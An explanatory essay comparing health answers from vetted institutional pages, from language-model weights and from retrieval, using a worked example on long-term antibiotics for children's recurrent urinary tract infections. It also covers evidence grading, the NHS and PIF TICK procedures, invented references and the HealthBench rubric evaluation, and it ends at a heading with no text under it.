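# Health Answers from Vetted Sources and from Model Weights

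## Three ways to answer a health question

Health information is what people read or hear outside the consulting room to make sense of a symptom, diagnosis or treatment. Health services, charities and commercial publishers have put it on the web since the 1990s, and most readers have reached it through a search engine. With a chatbot, a person types a question in ordinary words and gets an answer composed for that question. These answers can have quite different origins, and their wording does not always show which.

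### The routes

The oldest way to answer a health question is with a published page. A health service, guideline body or research organisation writes a document, checks it under a stated procedure (which may include approval by a clinician and a grading of the evidence) and publishes it under its own name. Such a document is a vetted source. "Vetted" refers to the procedure, so the page can still be wrong or out of date. The reader has to find the page and work out whether it applies to the case at hand.

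The other two routes use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts billions of numbers in the program, called weights or parameters. A model that predicts medical text well has to capture a good deal of medicine, and *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) describes this knowledge as deeply encoded in the weights. Parametric generation is answering from the weights alone, with no document supplied. The weights contain no record of which document each fact came from or when the model learned it.

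In the third route, software searches a collection of documents, the corpus, for passages relevant to the question. It gives them to the model along with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The corpus may be the open web, a database of research abstracts or a closed set of vetted sources, and the choice matters a great deal. The purpose is grounding, which means basing an answer on identified documents so that a reader can check its claims against them. Retrieval makes grounding possible but does not guarantee it, because the model can still draw on its weights and may write things that the passages do not support.

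Chatbot users often cannot tell which of these they are getting, because the same product may search the web for one question and answer the next from its weights. An answer that names a study did not necessarily come from a search. Vladika and colleagues gave their models no documents, but many of the answers referred to particular Cochrane reviews, some of them a decade old.

### How many people ask

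More than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June. The count includes questions about insurance problems and healthier habits as well as symptoms and lab results. In late July, when OpenAI launched a dedicated health section in ChatGPT, CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) put the figure at hundreds of millions a week.

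Independent US data are consistent with this. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). Of these, 28% said they use chatbots to get health information quickly, 25% to find out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health said they find the information at least somewhat helpful.

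Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses actual ChatGPT conversations, so it doesn't depend on people's memories as surveys do. A panel of volunteers shared their conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Of the 3.4 million conversations, 10.2% were mainly about health and medicine, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects, and 49% of the panel had at least one conversation that touched on health. Mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. People who volunteer to share their chats may not be typical, so the exact percentages may differ for ChatGPT users in general.

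More US adults still get health information from institutions than from chatbots. In an October 2025 Pew survey, summarised in Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, 60% said they got health information at least sometimes from major health websites, 45% from government health agencies and 22% from AI chatbots. But people may treat the answers differently. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, including 63 who had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they got, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Chatbot users were also less likely to follow the advice (30 of the 63 did), so the low rate of checking may partly reflect people who never meant to act on the answer. The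 sample of 63 is too small to do more than suggest that many chatbot answers go unchecked.

### Three questions a patient could ask

If few readers check, what a check would find matters a good deal. What it would find depends on three properties, and a patient could phrase each one as a question.

Provenance is the traceable link from a claim to the evidence and people behind it. Patients want to know where a claim comes from and whether they can look at the source. A bare link to a website is weak provenance, while a link to a dated review that lists its trials is much stronger, because a doctor or persistent patient can trace the claim back to those trials.

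All three routes lag behind research, so their advice may be out of date. An institution has to notice new evidence and revise its page. A model's weights don't change until the developer trains the model further or replaces it, and its training data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. A retrieval system can be as current as its corpus if it retrieves the newest document.

People tend to think about accountability, meaning who stands behind an answer and who will correct it, only after something has gone wrong. A vetted source carries an institution's name and often its authors' names. A company stands behind a chatbot's answer, but with billions of health messages a week, no clinician can read each answer before it goes out. Instead, OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses and whose feedback becomes the criteria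 for grading the model.

The answers can still be good. In OpenAI's comparison, physicians rated responses from its GPT-5.5 Instant model above those that other physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access. But even when an answer is better than a doctor's, the patient may not be able to tell where it came from, how old the underlying information is, or who would correct it if it were wrong.

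### An example: antibiotics to prevent repeat infections

This section compares the three routes on one question, whether long-term antibiotic use prevents repeat urinary tract infections in children. These infections of the bladder or kidneys are common, make children ill and can damage the kidneys. Some doctors therefore prescribe a low daily dose of antibiotic for months or years, though the bacteria may become resistant. Vladika and colleagues use the question to illustrate a dataset of medical questions on which the evidence has changed.

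Cochrane's *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* is the most thorough account of that evidence. Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the trials on one question. It published versions of this review under the same title in October 2001, July 2006, March 2011 and April 2019. The table gives the results as risk ratios. A ratio of 0.75 means that children on antibiotics had 75% of the risk of children on placebo or no treatment, and 1 means no difference. The 95% interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

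| Version | Trials against placebo or no treatment | Risk ratio for repeat infection (95% interval) | Reviewers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 trials, 151 children | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.77) | Large, properly randomised trials needed |
| 2006 | 5 trials, 406 children | 0.44 (0.19 to 1.00) | Large, properly randomised trials needed |
| 2011 | 5 trials analysed, 1,069 children | All trials: 0.75 (0.36 to 1.53). Low risk of bias: 0.68 (0.48 to 0.95) | Small benefit, to weigh against resistance |
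| 2019 | 6 trials, 1,088 children | All trials: 0.75 (0.28 to 1.98). Concealed allocation: 0.68 (0.48 to 0.95) | Possible benefit, perhaps small, to weigh against resistance |

The early trials made antibiotics look very effective, but in the first version of their review the reviewers warned that most of the studies were poorly designed, with biases known to exaggerate a treatment's effect. The apparent effect shrank as larger trials arrived. (The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the 2006 figure counts positive urine cultures and the later ones count infections with symptoms.) By 2011 the pooled result of all trials no longer ruled out the possibility that antibiotics had no effect. Only the more rigorous trials still showed a benefit, with the risk reduced by about a third. In 2019 the reviewers stressed trials with concealed allocation, in which the staff who enrol a child cannot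 foresee which treatment the child will get.

The evidence of harm is no firmer. In the three trials that reported on resistance, children on antibiotics had 2.4 times the risk of an infection resistant to their drug, but the interval, 0.62 to 9.26, includes no difference. Yet in the plain-language summary, the reviewers told parents that future infections are "likely to be caused by" resistant bacteria, which is much more definite than their abstract. Even within one vetted source, the answer a person gets depends somewhat on which part they read.

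Vladika and colleagues date the call for large trials to 2011, but the sentence they quote is from the 2006 abstract. By 2011 the reviewers had already concluded that there was a small benefit. Anyone can catch this mistake because each version of the review is public and dated.

Cochrane's site still showed the 2019 version of the review in June 2026. Gabrielle Williams and Jonathan Craig searched for trials up to 30 July 2018, so the search is now more than eight years old. They advise reserving long-term antibiotics for children at high risk of repeat infection, such as young infants, and those for whom doctors would strongly want to prevent another infection, such as children with kidney abnormalities.

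Guideline bodies such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) turn reviews of evidence into advice for doctors. For under-16s with recurrent infections, NICE tells prescribers to consider a trial of daily antibiotics only with specialist advice, and only if hygiene measures or an antiseptic drug called methenamine hippurate have not worked or are unsuitable. It also tells them to take account of the "uncertain evidence of benefit" and to review the treatment at least every six months. The core of this advice dates from 2018, before the latest version of the Cochrane review, but is consistent with it. NICE added the recommendations on methenamine in December 2024, according to its update record.

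### What each route returns

A parent who goes to the institutions gets the material above more or less as published. The Cochrane page has a readable summary, but a parent has to judge whether a particular child counts as high-risk. The NICE guideline is written for prescribers, and its most useful sentences are among dosing tables. Patient pages are easier to read but less detailed. An undated copy of *About urinary tract infections in children*, from Scotland's health information service, NHS inform, covers the matter in one sentence, explaining that a child with a problem that raises the risk, such as faulty valves that let urine flow the wrong way, may get long-term low-dose antibiotics. All of these pages do well on provenance and accountability. Their record on updating is mixed, but the reader can usually see the dates.

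A strong current model answering from its weights would most likely give an answer close to the 2019 conclusion, that the benefit is modest, resistance is a risk and the decision is one for a paediatrician. Cochrane's text has been public for seven years, and many other pages repeat it. The answer would probably also be clearer than the guideline and fit the child the parent described. But all four versions of the review, and two decades of commentary on them, were plausibly in the training data. If the model wrote that antibiotics cut the risk by more than half, the parent could not tell that the figure dates from 2006. The answer would also lack NICE's new advice on methenamine if the training data ended before December 2024.

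With retrieval, the answer depends on what the search finds. If it finds the 2019 review and the NICE recommendation, the parent gets a short answer with two links and can check both in a few minutes. The search can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice, because four abstracts share one title and medical search sites still carry the old ones. A model that receives the 2006 abstract and follows it faithfully will report that nobody knows yet and that large trials are needed, and it will cite a real Cochrane review.

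A system can also go wrong with another guideline, NICE's *Urinary tract infection in under 16s*. One recommendation is not to give preventive antibiotics routinely after a first infection. The next refers readers elsewhere for recurrent infections, which NICE defines for children as three or more bladder infections, or two infections of which at least one reached the kidneys. Asked whether a child with recurrent infections should take preventive antibiotics, a system that retrieves only the first recommendation would answer "no" and link to NICE, citing a current, vetted passage that doesn't apply to that child.

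## How health institutions check and grade patient information

A vetted health page usually depends on two kinds of checking. First, reviewers grade the research and a guideline panel decides how strongly to recommend a treatment, often in a different organisation from the one that publishes the page. Editors and clinicians then check that the text is accurate, safe and easy to read. A page that passes this second check can still leave readers with little idea of how strong the evidence is.

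### One page on the NHS website

The NHS website is the public information site of England's National Health Service. Its *Content policy* requires staff to consult reputable sources of clinical evidence, such as NICE and its Clinical Knowledge Summaries (short digests for GPs). Someone writing a new page on urinary tract infections in children will therefore often rely on NICE's judgement of the antibiotic trials instead of assessing the trials themselves. Staff also draw on research with patients and the public, and on the experience of patients, practising doctors, charities, patient organisations and the medical royal colleges, which are the professional bodies of the specialties.

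A senior member of staff then checks the draft for accuracy, balance, accessibility and tone. Next, at least one clinician must sign off the page as accurate, clinically safe and in line with the relevant evidence. The number and seniority of the clinicians depend on the content.

| Content | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| All clinical information | One member of the internal clinical team |
| New content, major changes, videos and images | Two members of the internal clinical team |
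| Public health emergencies or fast-changing public health policy, if the clinical team sees a possible clinical, system-wide or reputational impact | The Chief Medical Officer of NHS Digital, or a delegate |

Two clinicians must check the new page on infections, and one must check any small later change. The internal team decides whether outside specialists, such as a children's kidney specialist, also read the page, and it gives the final approval.

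If the government has a policy on the subject, an official at the Department of Health and Social Care or NHS England also checks the page against that policy, rather than against the scientific evidence. A page about vaccination or screening has to describe what the health service offers, which depends on cost and capacity as well as evidence. Finally, editors look for common factual errors, spelling and grammar mistakes, and departures from house style.

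The policy makes accountability clear. A Clinical Lead answers for the evidence and clinical safety of the content, a Content Director answers for editorial standards, and staff must disclose financial interests in healthcare companies. The policy is weaker on provenance. Every page shows a publication date, but readers have to ask for the sources, and the policy does not require pages to name the clinicians who approved them. The institution assures readers that it checked the content but does not give them the material they would need to repeat the check. Staff last reviewed the policy in October 2022, and it still refers to NHS Digital, which NHS England absorbed in 2023.

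The NHS's *Standard for creating health content*, updated in January 2024, is meant for any organisation that produces health information. Its essential requirements are clinical approval, high-quality evidence, a planned review cycle and plain English. Keeping a record of the sources, showing the date of the last check and testing the content with users are only best practice. An organisation could therefore meet every essential requirement and still be unable to tell a patient which study a sentence came from.

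### Other institutions, other procedures

According to NHS inform's *How this information was written*, content designers and clinical experts work together to write most pages for the Scottish service, using guidelines from NICE and from SIGN, Scotland's guideline body. The experts sign off the result, a second member of the content team checks style and spelling, and where possible the team tests the draft with users. A clinician who helps with the wording can catch a misleading simplification early, but people who approve a text they helped write are less likely to notice its faults than clinicians who haven't seen it before.

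MedlinePlus, the patient site of the US National Library of Medicine, mostly selects and licenses other people's material. It draws on about 500 organisations and offers more than 21,000 links in English. For links to sites outside government, staff follow MedlinePlus' *Guidelines for Links* and look mainly at the publisher, checking whether it aims to inform patients, lists advisers with health expertise, is selling something, and keeps advertising separate from content. Staff vet the website, but no clinician at the library signs off on each linked page.

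Other parts of MedlinePlus have their own rules. Experts in genetics review the genetics summaries before publication. The encyclopedia consists of nearly 4,500 articles licensed from the publisher A.D.A.M., and each page lists a review date and the names of its medical reviewers near the bottom, which is more than the NHS website provides. MedlinePlus therefore combines material vetted by several procedures of different strictness.

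The US National Cancer Institute examines the underlying research most closely. Its PDQ (Physician Data Query) summaries review the evidence on cancer care for health professionals, and most also come in a patient version. Six boards of specialists are responsible for them. According to *Editorial Processes for PDQ® Health Professional Cancer Information*, staff run over 300 searches of the research literature every month. Librarians remove articles from foreign-language journals and from journals that board members consider generally weak. Managers read the remaining abstracts and pass on the studies that meet the board's standards. Board members read these studies in full and propose changes, which almost always go to a meeting where the whole board decides what to include and how to describe it. Members of a separate advisory board also review each summary.

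The boards rank studies by design and by what the researchers measured, so a trial showing longer survival counts for more than one showing that tumours shrank. Board members' names are public. Members with a conflict of interest must stay out of the discussion, but they don't have to disclose what the conflict is. The boards present the evidence on treatments but don't recommend whether a patient should have them.

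In May 2026, the page describing this procedure carried a notice that the information was not being reviewed or updated because of restructuring and staff cuts in the health department. The main PDQ page had no such notice in late November.

### What the PIF TICK certifies

A quality mark is meant to spare patients from having to study these procedures themselves. The NHS used to certify information producers under a scheme called the Information Standard, but it has closed that scheme, and the replacement standard doesn't include certification. The UK's remaining independently assessed mark is the PIF TICK, launched in 2020 by the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for producers of health information.

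To earn the PIF TICK, an organisation has to meet ten criteria and pass an assessment every year, according to the Patient Information Forum's *About PIF TICK*. The criteria include trained staff, reliable and up-to-date evidence, and the involvement of patients. The first criterion covers the organisation's system for producing information. The forum's *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (2024) lists its requirements as a designated person accountable for quality, a documented process, version control, a record of conflicts of interest, evidence of sign-off and a yearly review of the process. An applicant first compares its own process with the criteria. The forum then does an initial assessment and draws up an improvement plan, and the organisation may use the logo once it has carried out the plan.

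The mark certifies how a producer works, so a leaflet can carry it without an assessor having read that leaflet. The forum does spot-check randomly chosen organisations that have held the mark for at least two years, examining whether information that displays the logo meets the criteria and its audience's needs. These checks are useful because a documented process can look better than the pages it produces. But the forum coaches the members it certifies, and two certified charities could still publish conflicting advice on the same treatment.

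### Grading the evidence

Writers of patient pages mostly depend on reviewers and guideline panels to judge the strength of the evidence. Many of these reviewers and panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Researchers began work on it in 2000 because health organisations were grading evidence in confusingly different ways. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*.

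Raters grade each outcome separately, so for preventive antibiotics in children, repeat infections get one grade and resistant infections another. Each grade expresses how certain raters are that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range. A rater could therefore be quite sure that a drug prevents some infections but much less sure that it prevents enough of them to be worth taking.

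There are four levels. Reviewers commonly attach a standard phrase to each, shown here for a treatment that lowers a risk.

| Certainty | What it means | Common wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate | "may reduce" |
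| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

The starting level depends on study design. Randomised trials start at high, because chance decides who gets the treatment and the groups should otherwise be alike. Studies without randomisation start at low, because doctors and patients choose the treatment. The treated patients may have been sicker or healthier to begin with, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that.

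Raters then look for five problems. Each can lower the grade by one level, or by two if it is very serious.

- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws that could distort the result, for example if staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, or if many patients dropped out.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree by more than chance would explain.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones that matter for the decision.
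- Imprecision: there are too few data, so the interval around the estimate includes effects that would lead to different decisions.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared. A set of small trials funded by industry should raise this suspicion.

Three things can raise the grade, mainly for studies without randomisation. The first is a large effect, by convention a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5. A ratio above 5 or below 0.2 can raise the grade by two levels. The second is a dose-response gradient, where larger doses go with larger effects. The third is a remaining bias that would have worked against the result, as when sicker patients got the drug and still did better.

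The starting levels have sensible exceptions. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colonoscopy. A study of more than 97,000 people who had the procedure found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. The study had no comparison group, which would normally put it at very low certainty. But hardly anyone's bowel bleeds or perforates spontaneously in a given month, so the estimate is as trustworthy as one from a rigorous trial.

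Reviewers who use GRADE can still reach different ratings. To judge risk of bias, they go through a checklist for each study and then decide how many failed items make the whole study unreliable. Guyatt and colleagues describe one team that set the threshold at a single item, another at two out of seven and a third at three out of eight. They consider one or two reasonable and anything more questionable, but they concede that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. Studies of Cochrane's own checklist have also found that reviewers often reach different verdicts with it. If reviewers follow GRADE, though, their reasons are on record and others can dispute them.

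### From evidence to advice

The strength of a recommendation is a separate judgement. A panel can recommend for or against something, and each recommendation is either strong or conditional (also called weak). The panel weighs benefits against harms and considers the certainty of the evidence, patients' values and the use of resources. According to *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines*, a strong recommendation should suit all or almost all patients, so a doctor needn't go through the evidence with each of them. When a recommendation is conditional, the right choice varies from patient to patient.

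Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the evidence is of high or moderate certainty, although a panel may make one on weak evidence in special circumstances. High certainty alone does not justify a strong recommendation. Researchers may be highly certain both that a cancer drug prolongs life and that it is seriously toxic, which still leaves the patient with a close decision.

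The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel on preventive care, assigns a single letter grade based on how large the net benefit (benefits minus harms) is and how certain the panel is of it. The panel uses a grid in its procedure manual to determine the grade.

| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit, or net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
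| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

Doctors should offer services graded A or B, offer C services to selected patients and discourage D services. An I means the evidence is insufficient and is not a recommendation. Two-thirds of the current members must vote for a grade, and the minutes record the result but not the vote count.

A single letter is easy to use, but it doesn't show which of the two judgements determined it. Screening for colorectal cancer gets a B for adults aged 45 to 49, an A from 50 to 75 and a C above 75, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*. A 47-year-old can't tell from the B whether the panel expects a smaller benefit at that age or is less sure of the benefit. The two schemes also differ when the evidence is weak, because a GRADE panel will usually still give conditional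 advice and the task force gives none.

The letters also have financial consequences, because most US insurers must cover A and B services without charging the patient, so the panel's independence is important. It met in November 2026 for the first time since March 2025. Some members complained that health department officials had edited one of its recommendations, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

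### Grading the antibiotics example

The 2019 Cochrane review of long-term antibiotics for children has enough data to illustrate the grading method, though the reviewers' own grades may differ from those given here. Its evidence on repeat infections comes from six randomised trials, so the grade starts at high.

The main worry is bias, because in some trials staff could foresee which treatment a child would get. Guyatt and colleagues give a rule for this. If the sound and flawed trials agree, the rater uses them all and doesn't lower the grade. If they differ in an important way and the sound trials supply enough evidence, the rater uses only those. Here the risk ratios are similar, at 0.75 for all trials and 0.68 for those with concealed allocation, but the interval for all trials is far wider (0.28 to 1.98, against 0.48 to 0.95). More data normally make an interval narrower, so the added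 trials probably conflict with the rest, which is a reason to rely on the concealed trials.

Whether an interval of 0.48 to 0.95 is precise enough depends on how many children would avoid an infection. Suppose 20 out of 100 children without antibiotics would have another infection. A ratio of 0.68 lowers that to about 14, with an interval of 10 to 19. So antibiotics might prevent another infection in as many as ten of the 100 children or as few as one. Many parents would accept months of daily medicine for the larger benefit, but few would for the smaller one. A rater would reasonably take off one level for imprecision, which leaves moderate certainty.

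A more cautious rater might keep all six trials, which gives an estimate of 15 infections per 100 children, with a range from 6 to 40. Antibiotics could therefore prevent most repeat infections or double them. Because the trials conflict and the estimate is very imprecise, this rater lowers the certainty by two levels, to low. Both raters have followed the method, but the first would write that antibiotics "probably reduce" repeat infections and the second that they "may reduce" them.

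Certainty about the harm is low on either reading, because the interval for resistant infections runs from a modest fall in risk to a ninefold rise. A panel would make a conditional recommendation, because the benefit is modest, the harm is poorly measured and families will differ in how they feel about daily medicine. NICE's advice to "consider" a trial of antibiotics is consistent with this.

### What a short phrase leaves out

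A patient page based on the cautious rating might read, "Long-term antibiotics may reduce the risk of another infection." This sentence is accurate and easy to read, but it leaves out the size of the benefit, the possibility that there is none, and the reasons for doubt, which include conflicting trials. The page also leaves out antibiotic resistance unless the writer adds a sentence on it.

Reviewers use "may" to signal low certainty, but parents can't tell whether a particular "may" came from a graded review or a careful editor. Patient pages also use the word for other purposes, as in "your child may have a scan", which describes what doctors sometimes do. The "likely" in Cochrane's summary for parents is ambiguous in the same way, since reviewers often use that word for moderate certainty.

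A page can avoid most of the loss with two lines such as "Of 100 children like yours, about 20 will have another infection without antibiotics and about 14 with them, though the studies leave room for a smaller benefit." The phrase "like yours" is the difficult part, because the number of infections without treatment depends on the child's age, anatomy and history, and a page has to give everyone the same figure or none.

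People can misunderstand a page even when it is easy to read. NHS inform's writers aim for a reading age of about 9, using short sentences and common words. Formulas for reading age generally measure the length of words and sentences, so "may reduce the risk" passes easily, whether or not the reader knows what it implies. Only tests with readers can show what they took from a page. NHS inform's team runs such tests where possible, and the English standard lists them as best practice. The institutions' documents describe in detail how staff make pages, but they contain no error rates or comprehension scores for the finished pages. The case for vetted pages therefore rests much more on the care that goes into them than on measured results.

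### Where vetting stops

Clinicians who sign off a page approve its text without knowing anything about the person reading it. NICE's definition of recurrent infection is exact, but to apply it parents have to know whether earlier infections reached the kidneys, and many won't. Graded advice has the same limit. The US task force generally weighs benefits against harms for whole populations, and its advice covers only people without symptoms of the condition in question. A conditional recommendation deliberately leaves the final decision to the patient and the doctor.

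Many health questions are not answered by any single page. MedlinePlus covers over 1,000 conditions and more than 1,800 drugs, but 1,800 drugs make about 1.6 million pairs, and a patient's age, pregnancy or kidney function adds further combinations. No editorial team could write and approve a page for each one. A parent whose child takes an epilepsy drug, vomited this morning's antibiotic and is about to fly abroad has to piece an answer together from several pages that were written separately. A chatbot will answer that question in a single reply, which is probably part of its appeal.

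Vetted sources also differ from country to country, sometimes with good reason. The US task force recommends screening for colorectal cancer from age 45, while England's programme sends its first invitations at 50. The task force writes for people in the United States and leaves cost out of its grades, whereas a publicly funded programme has to consider what it can afford and staff. A 46-year-old in Leeds who reads the American page will find sound advice about a test that the NHS doesn't routinely offer at that age.

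The Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* describes an open letter to the UK government that 115 organisations signed in November 2026. The forum's director, Sophie Randall, said that AI answers often rest on American sources that may not apply in the UK. The signatories want AI systems in the UK to prioritise verified NHS and UK-accredited sources, under a scheme that could build on the PIF TICK, the forum's own quality mark. The forum would gain from such a rule, and its members lose readers when people stop at the AI answer. But the complaint about American sources is fair, because a page's quality mark doesn't show whether its advice applies in Britain.

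## How a model answers from its weights

Developers train language models on text that includes American and British health pages, along with much that no institution has checked. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compared the training data of medical models developed since 2023. Every language model on their list was trained on web pages and medical publications, and most were also trained on guidelines and clinical trial reports. None was trained on records of how patients fared after treatment, so these models learn about a treatment from what people have written about it. The web text includes question-and-answer forums and social media. The scientific text comes mainly from the 30% to 50% of published studies that are free to read, according to researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from the University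 of Minnesota.

### How repetition becomes knowledge

During training, the model is given a stretch of text a huge number of times, and each time it gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real token. Suppose that 100 training passages contain the phrase "long-term antibiotics ... the risk of another infection", with the gap filled by "reduce" in 70 and "may reduce" in 30. If the model gives "reduce" a probability of p and "may reduce" the remaining 1 − p, its average error is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is smallest when p is 0.7, so the best prediction matches the proportions in the text. A reviewer who follows GRADE writes "may" because the certainty is low,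 but a model trained this way writes "may" about as often as other writers did in similar contexts, whatever their reasons. A hedge would become more probable after the words "the 2019 Cochrane review concluded that".

Repetition also affects whether a model can recall a fact at all. Each time a fact appears in the training text, it changes the weights a little, and the effect fades unless the fact appears again. In *NanoKnow* (2026), researchers counted how many documents in the training text of nanochat, a small open model, contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in five or fewer. In experiments reviewed in *Facts in Stats* (2025), models could use a fact to answer questions only if the training text had stated it in several different ways.

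Larger models remember more. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights could store 25 gigabytes of facts, far less than the text it trained on. Common facts can also suppress recall of rarer, related ones.

Repetition in the training text mostly helps a model answer medical questions correctly. Thousands of pages explain that antibiotics do not work against viruses, and a model will reliably get that right. But people also repeat advice for reasons other than the evidence behind it. Advice that doctors gave for 20 years fills more pages than the recommendation that replaced it, which is one reason accuracy tends to be lower on newer medicine. For example, there are decades of text about low-dose antibiotics and much less about NICE's 2024 recommendations on methenamine.

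### Why dates and grades come loose

Each of a model's weights helps to store many unrelated facts, and training on all four versions of the Cochrane review on children's antibiotics adjusted the same set of weights. A guideline body could keep its recommendations in a database, with one row for each and separate fields for the date, the issuing body, the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence. An editor could then correct one field without changing the rest, but a model's weights have no such fields.

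A model can still learn that Cochrane updated the review in 2019, but only as a separate fact that it may not recall. Many pages repeat the claim that antibiotics prevent infections without mentioning Cochrane, the year or the certainty of the evidence. The model is therefore likely to learn the claim more firmly than the details a reader would need to judge it.

Learned associations can also work in only one direction. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises research which found that models given extra training on "A is B" did not learn that "B is A". A model might therefore describe a review's findings correctly when a user names the review, yet fail to name it when asked where the findings come from.

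### Invented references

A model answers from its weights by writing one token at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it has just calculated. It doesn't look anything up, so it has no document to cite. If the user asks for a source, the model writes the reference the same way it wrote the answer.

A model learns the format of references much better than the details of any one reference. Its training text contains millions of references, all with surnames, a title made of stock phrases, a journal, a year and page numbers, but a particular reference may appear only a few times. When citing an obscure study, the model may therefore combine real researchers with a plausible title for a paper that none of them wrote.

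Models from late 2025 still invented references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* covers questions about a common skin condition. The share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less harmful because a missing reference doesn't mislead anyone.

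A reference recalled from the weights can also be correct, in which case the reader can look up the study. The study may not support the answer, but that is also true of a retrieved source.

### Tracing an answer to training text

Software can partly trace a model's answer back to its training text. Some tools search that text for passages that contain the same fact or share long runs of words with the answer. Others estimate how much the answer would have changed if a particular document had been left out. These tools can show that a claim appeared in the training text, how often, and on what kind of site.

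Finding a claim in a model's training text does not prove that the model got it from that passage, and a common claim may have thousands of matches. A search for the benefits of preventive antibiotics would find the 2006 and 2019 reviews, newspaper articles about both and parents' posts on forums. Finding no match proves little either, since a model can correctly combine facts from separate documents. Search tools also need access to the training text, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish.

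Developers can test whether a model doesn't know a fact because it was missing from the training text or because the model failed to learn it. For the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), they turned web search off so that short factual questions would test only the weights. They then collected web pages that helped with those questions, confirmed that training on these pages raised the scores, and checked whether the pages had been in the original training text. The method improves a model's average performance, but a patient can't use it to trace a particular sentence to its source.

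### How physicians check a model

Physicians check samples of a model's behaviour rather than approving each answer. The best-known tool for this is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each conversation's set of criteria is called its rubric, and the median rubric has 11 criteria.

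Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Citation Matter?* that each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. One gives 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another takes off 8 if the answer recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The score is the total points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the maximum possible.

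A rubric for the question about children's antibiotics might give 7 points for mentioning resistance, 5 for advising the parent to see a specialist and 3 for asking about kidney abnormalities. It might take off 8 for claiming that every child with repeat infections needs daily antibiotics. An answer that meets only the first two criteria gets 12 points out of 15, or 80%. If it also makes the false claim, its score falls to 27%.

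Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, because physicians could not grade every answer from every new model. Agnoli and colleagues tested it on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with the physicians was 0.71, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another (0.68).

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 HealthBench physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and disagreed about middling ones. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases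 might therefore reduce the disagreement a little, but most of it remains unexplained.

More seriously, rubrics can only check for what their writers thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert a single medical error into each. Clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers and judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment about 80% of the time. The rubric scores often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high got practically the same score as the safe one. Rubrics did best when a criterion named the specific fact to check.

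The criteria also have no formal link to graded evidence, a criticism made in *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark built from guidelines. A HealthBench criterion records what a physician expects of a good answer, but the rubric would not show if that physician's knowledge was out of date because, for example, they had last read the Cochrane review in 2006.

### From ratings to weights

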